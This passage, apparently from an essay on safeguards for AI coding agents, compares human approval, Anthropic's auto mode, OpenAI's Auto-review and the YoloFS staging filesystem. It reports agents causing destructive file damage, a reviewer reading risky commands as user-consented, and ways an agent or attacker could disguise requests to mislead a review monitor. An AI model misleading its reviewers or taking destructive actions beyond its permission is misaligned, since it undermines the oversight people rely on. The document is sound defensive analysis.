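The 1,053 commands in the table come from a direct comparison of auto mode with people. A research vendor hired professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode alone stopped 800 commands, and the tester alone stopped 6.

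This is much closer to the measurement missing from the 93% approval figure, because the researchers knew which request was harmful. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the testers' decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

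The 13.6% probably understates how careful developers are with their own work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. In the smaller studies by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan, people with ordinary prompts stopped 45% to 60% of bad requests, but they saw far more of them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result and did not report how often commands were wrongly blocked in the same sessions.

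Human and model reviewers also fail in different ways. A tired person may not read the command at all. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. If Ana read that command, she would know at once that she hadn't meant that.

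Unlike a human reviewer, a model doesn't get bored, but it can repeat the same error. A phrasing that misleads it once may mislead it on every computer that runs it, and an attacker can test phrasings beforehand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. According to the August announcement, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts switched off. For those sessions, even an imperfect reviewer is a clear improvement.

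### A reviewer at Codex's sandbox boundary

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026, but with a narrower role. In *Auto-review*, the reviewer approves or denies requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and the sandbox's limits stay the same.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

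OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic actions in which an agent overreached, and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The prompt-injection rate falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say that many of those misses weren't serious. These rates don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because the test cases differ.

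Trajectory Labs ran both products on the same attacks. With Auto-review, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access. Claude's rate was lower, mostly because of the model, as its result without auto mode shows. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so Codex's rate may have changed.

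Auto-review does not review actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm there, or disguise a harmful request as harmless. In testing, they also found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

### YoloFS: changes that wait for the user

YoloFS, the research filesystem from Wisconsin, makes damage inside the workspace reversible. It runs on Linux, between the agent's commands and the real files. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and shows the agent the changed version. The real file stays as it was until the user reviews and commits the change, and the agent can't commit anything itself.

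After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the user can still see them.

YoloFS also has rules for paths, which can permit access, refuse it, limit it to reading, or ask the user. The rule for the nearest enclosing directory applies. When a program tries to access a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user doesn't have to restart the command after answering, and can save the answer as a rule, so the policy grows during the session. If the user doesn't reply in time, YoloFS refuses the access.

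Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made it easier for agents to find the trap in advance.

| Setup | Outcome in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | The agent reversed the damage in 8 and accepted it in 3 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 |
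| Codex | Asked to rerun the command outside the sandbox in all 11 |
| GitHub Copilot | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 |

Nobody told Claude to look for damage. In the three tasks where it accepted the changes, they seemed to fit the request. One deployment script deleted the source code after copying it, and Claude took this for normal behaviour. The user could still reject the changes before committing them, but the researchers didn't test whether users would notice the damage. A person who approves prompts without reading them may also commit changes without reading them.

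Codex's result shows the problem with letting users approve rerunning a command outside the sandbox. The sandbox interfered with every command, and the approval prompt showed the command but not the files it would delete. A user who approved the rerun would have removed the only limit that had prevented the damage.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each with one file operation, and counted how often a person had to respond:

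| Setup | Prompts per task inside the project | Outside the project | Through a symbolic link | Overall | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 99% |
| Claude Code | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 98% |
| Codex | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 96% |
| Gemini CLI | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 75% |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's permission prompts, but Codex needed equally few with an ordinary sandbox. The reduction therefore seems to come from letting the agent work inside the project without asking, which both systems do. Codex made more tool calls, 1.8 per task compared with 1.1, because it often ran a command in the sandbox first and then again outside. Unlike the ordinary sandbox, YoloFS asks about particular files and provides a way to reverse changes. The test program approved every request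 and chose "don't ask again" where it could, so the counts don't show how well people would answer.

### Why staging can't undo a read

Staging lets YoloFS undo a deletion because the original file still exists underneath, but YoloFS can't undo a read. If a command has printed Ana's cloud token, discarding the session doesn't take the token back from the model's provider. Staging also can't undo effects outside the filesystem. Visual Studio Code warns that restoring a project's files doesn't reverse network requests or deployments.

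YoloFS therefore asks before programs access the home directory. In the example of the malicious dependency, the user would see a request to read the SSH key rather than one to run a routine build command. The user can judge this request much more easily, but still can't undo a wrong answer.

Auto mode is weaker here, at least in its original design, because built-in file reads skip the reviewer. Skipping review makes sense for source code but not for a directory full of keys, so Ana needs path rules to protect the keys.

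### Exceptions to a boundary

The best argument for combining a sandbox with confirmation is that every reviewer makes mistakes, and a sandbox limits the damage each mistake can do. If Ana wrongly lets the agent write to her build cache, it can damage the cache, but if her approval is the only protection, one wrong answer can expose everything her account can reach. A request that nobody answers also does no harm when the default is to refuse. On this view, confirmation should grant exceptions to a default-deny sandbox, not replace it.

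A reviewer at the boundary can miss much of the harm. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 58% of the harm stayed inside the project, where Codex's reviewer would have seen none of it. This is a good reason to add staging or frequent backups, or to review risky commands inside the sandbox as well. The boundary is still worth keeping because it protects everything outside the project.

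The argument is also weaker if it relies on people paying more attention when they see fewer prompts, because Yan's participants didn't. The combination still reduces waiting and makes the consequences smaller, which seems enough to me to justify it.

A more serious problem is that exceptions can gradually remove the boundary. Each permanent permission remains in effect after the task that needed it is finished, and rerunning a command outside the sandbox removes every limit at once, as does an allow rule in Codex. The argument therefore holds only if the exceptions are narrow and somebody occasionally deletes the old ones.

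### An install, a deployment and a night without anyone watching

A one-off package install fits this approach well. The agent needs to reach one package server and write to one cache, and Ana can permit both for a single command. Any malicious code in the package runs with the same limits. It may still be able to read her keys and send them to the package server, if the server accepts uploads, so she should block reads in her home directory first. Auto mode's defaults make an exception for packages that the project already lists, but the reviewer has to judge a new one.

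A production deployment is harder to handle because the permitted action is itself risky. The sandbox can't distinguish a good release from a bad one, and permission to contact the server for the rest of the session would allow several deployments. Ana should approve a specific version for a specific environment after checking what it contains. The sandbox is still useful, since an agent without the deployment token can't deploy while it waits for her approval. Anthropic lists production deployments among the actions that auto mode blocks by default.

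Nobody is available to approve requests overnight. Claude Code starts unattended runs in Manual mode and refuses any call that still needs approval. This is safe, but a permission missing early in the run could waste the night. A model reviewer would keep the work moving. In OpenAI's illustration, refusing all 720 boundary requests would have stopped 713 that the reviewer considered acceptable. If Ana uses auto mode, the process ends after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, because there is no person to ask.

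Ana's choice should depend on what a wrongly approved action could reach. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI requires it to stay in a sandbox, adds known development directories beforehand, permits expected network destinations, and uses Auto-review for requests to go beyond those limits. Ana could use a similar setup, leave the production token out of the sandbox, and block reads of her home directory. A harmful action that the review misses could still ruin the night's work, so she should keep a copy of the project that the agent can't change. In the morning, she should review the changes before running any of them in her ordinary terminal.
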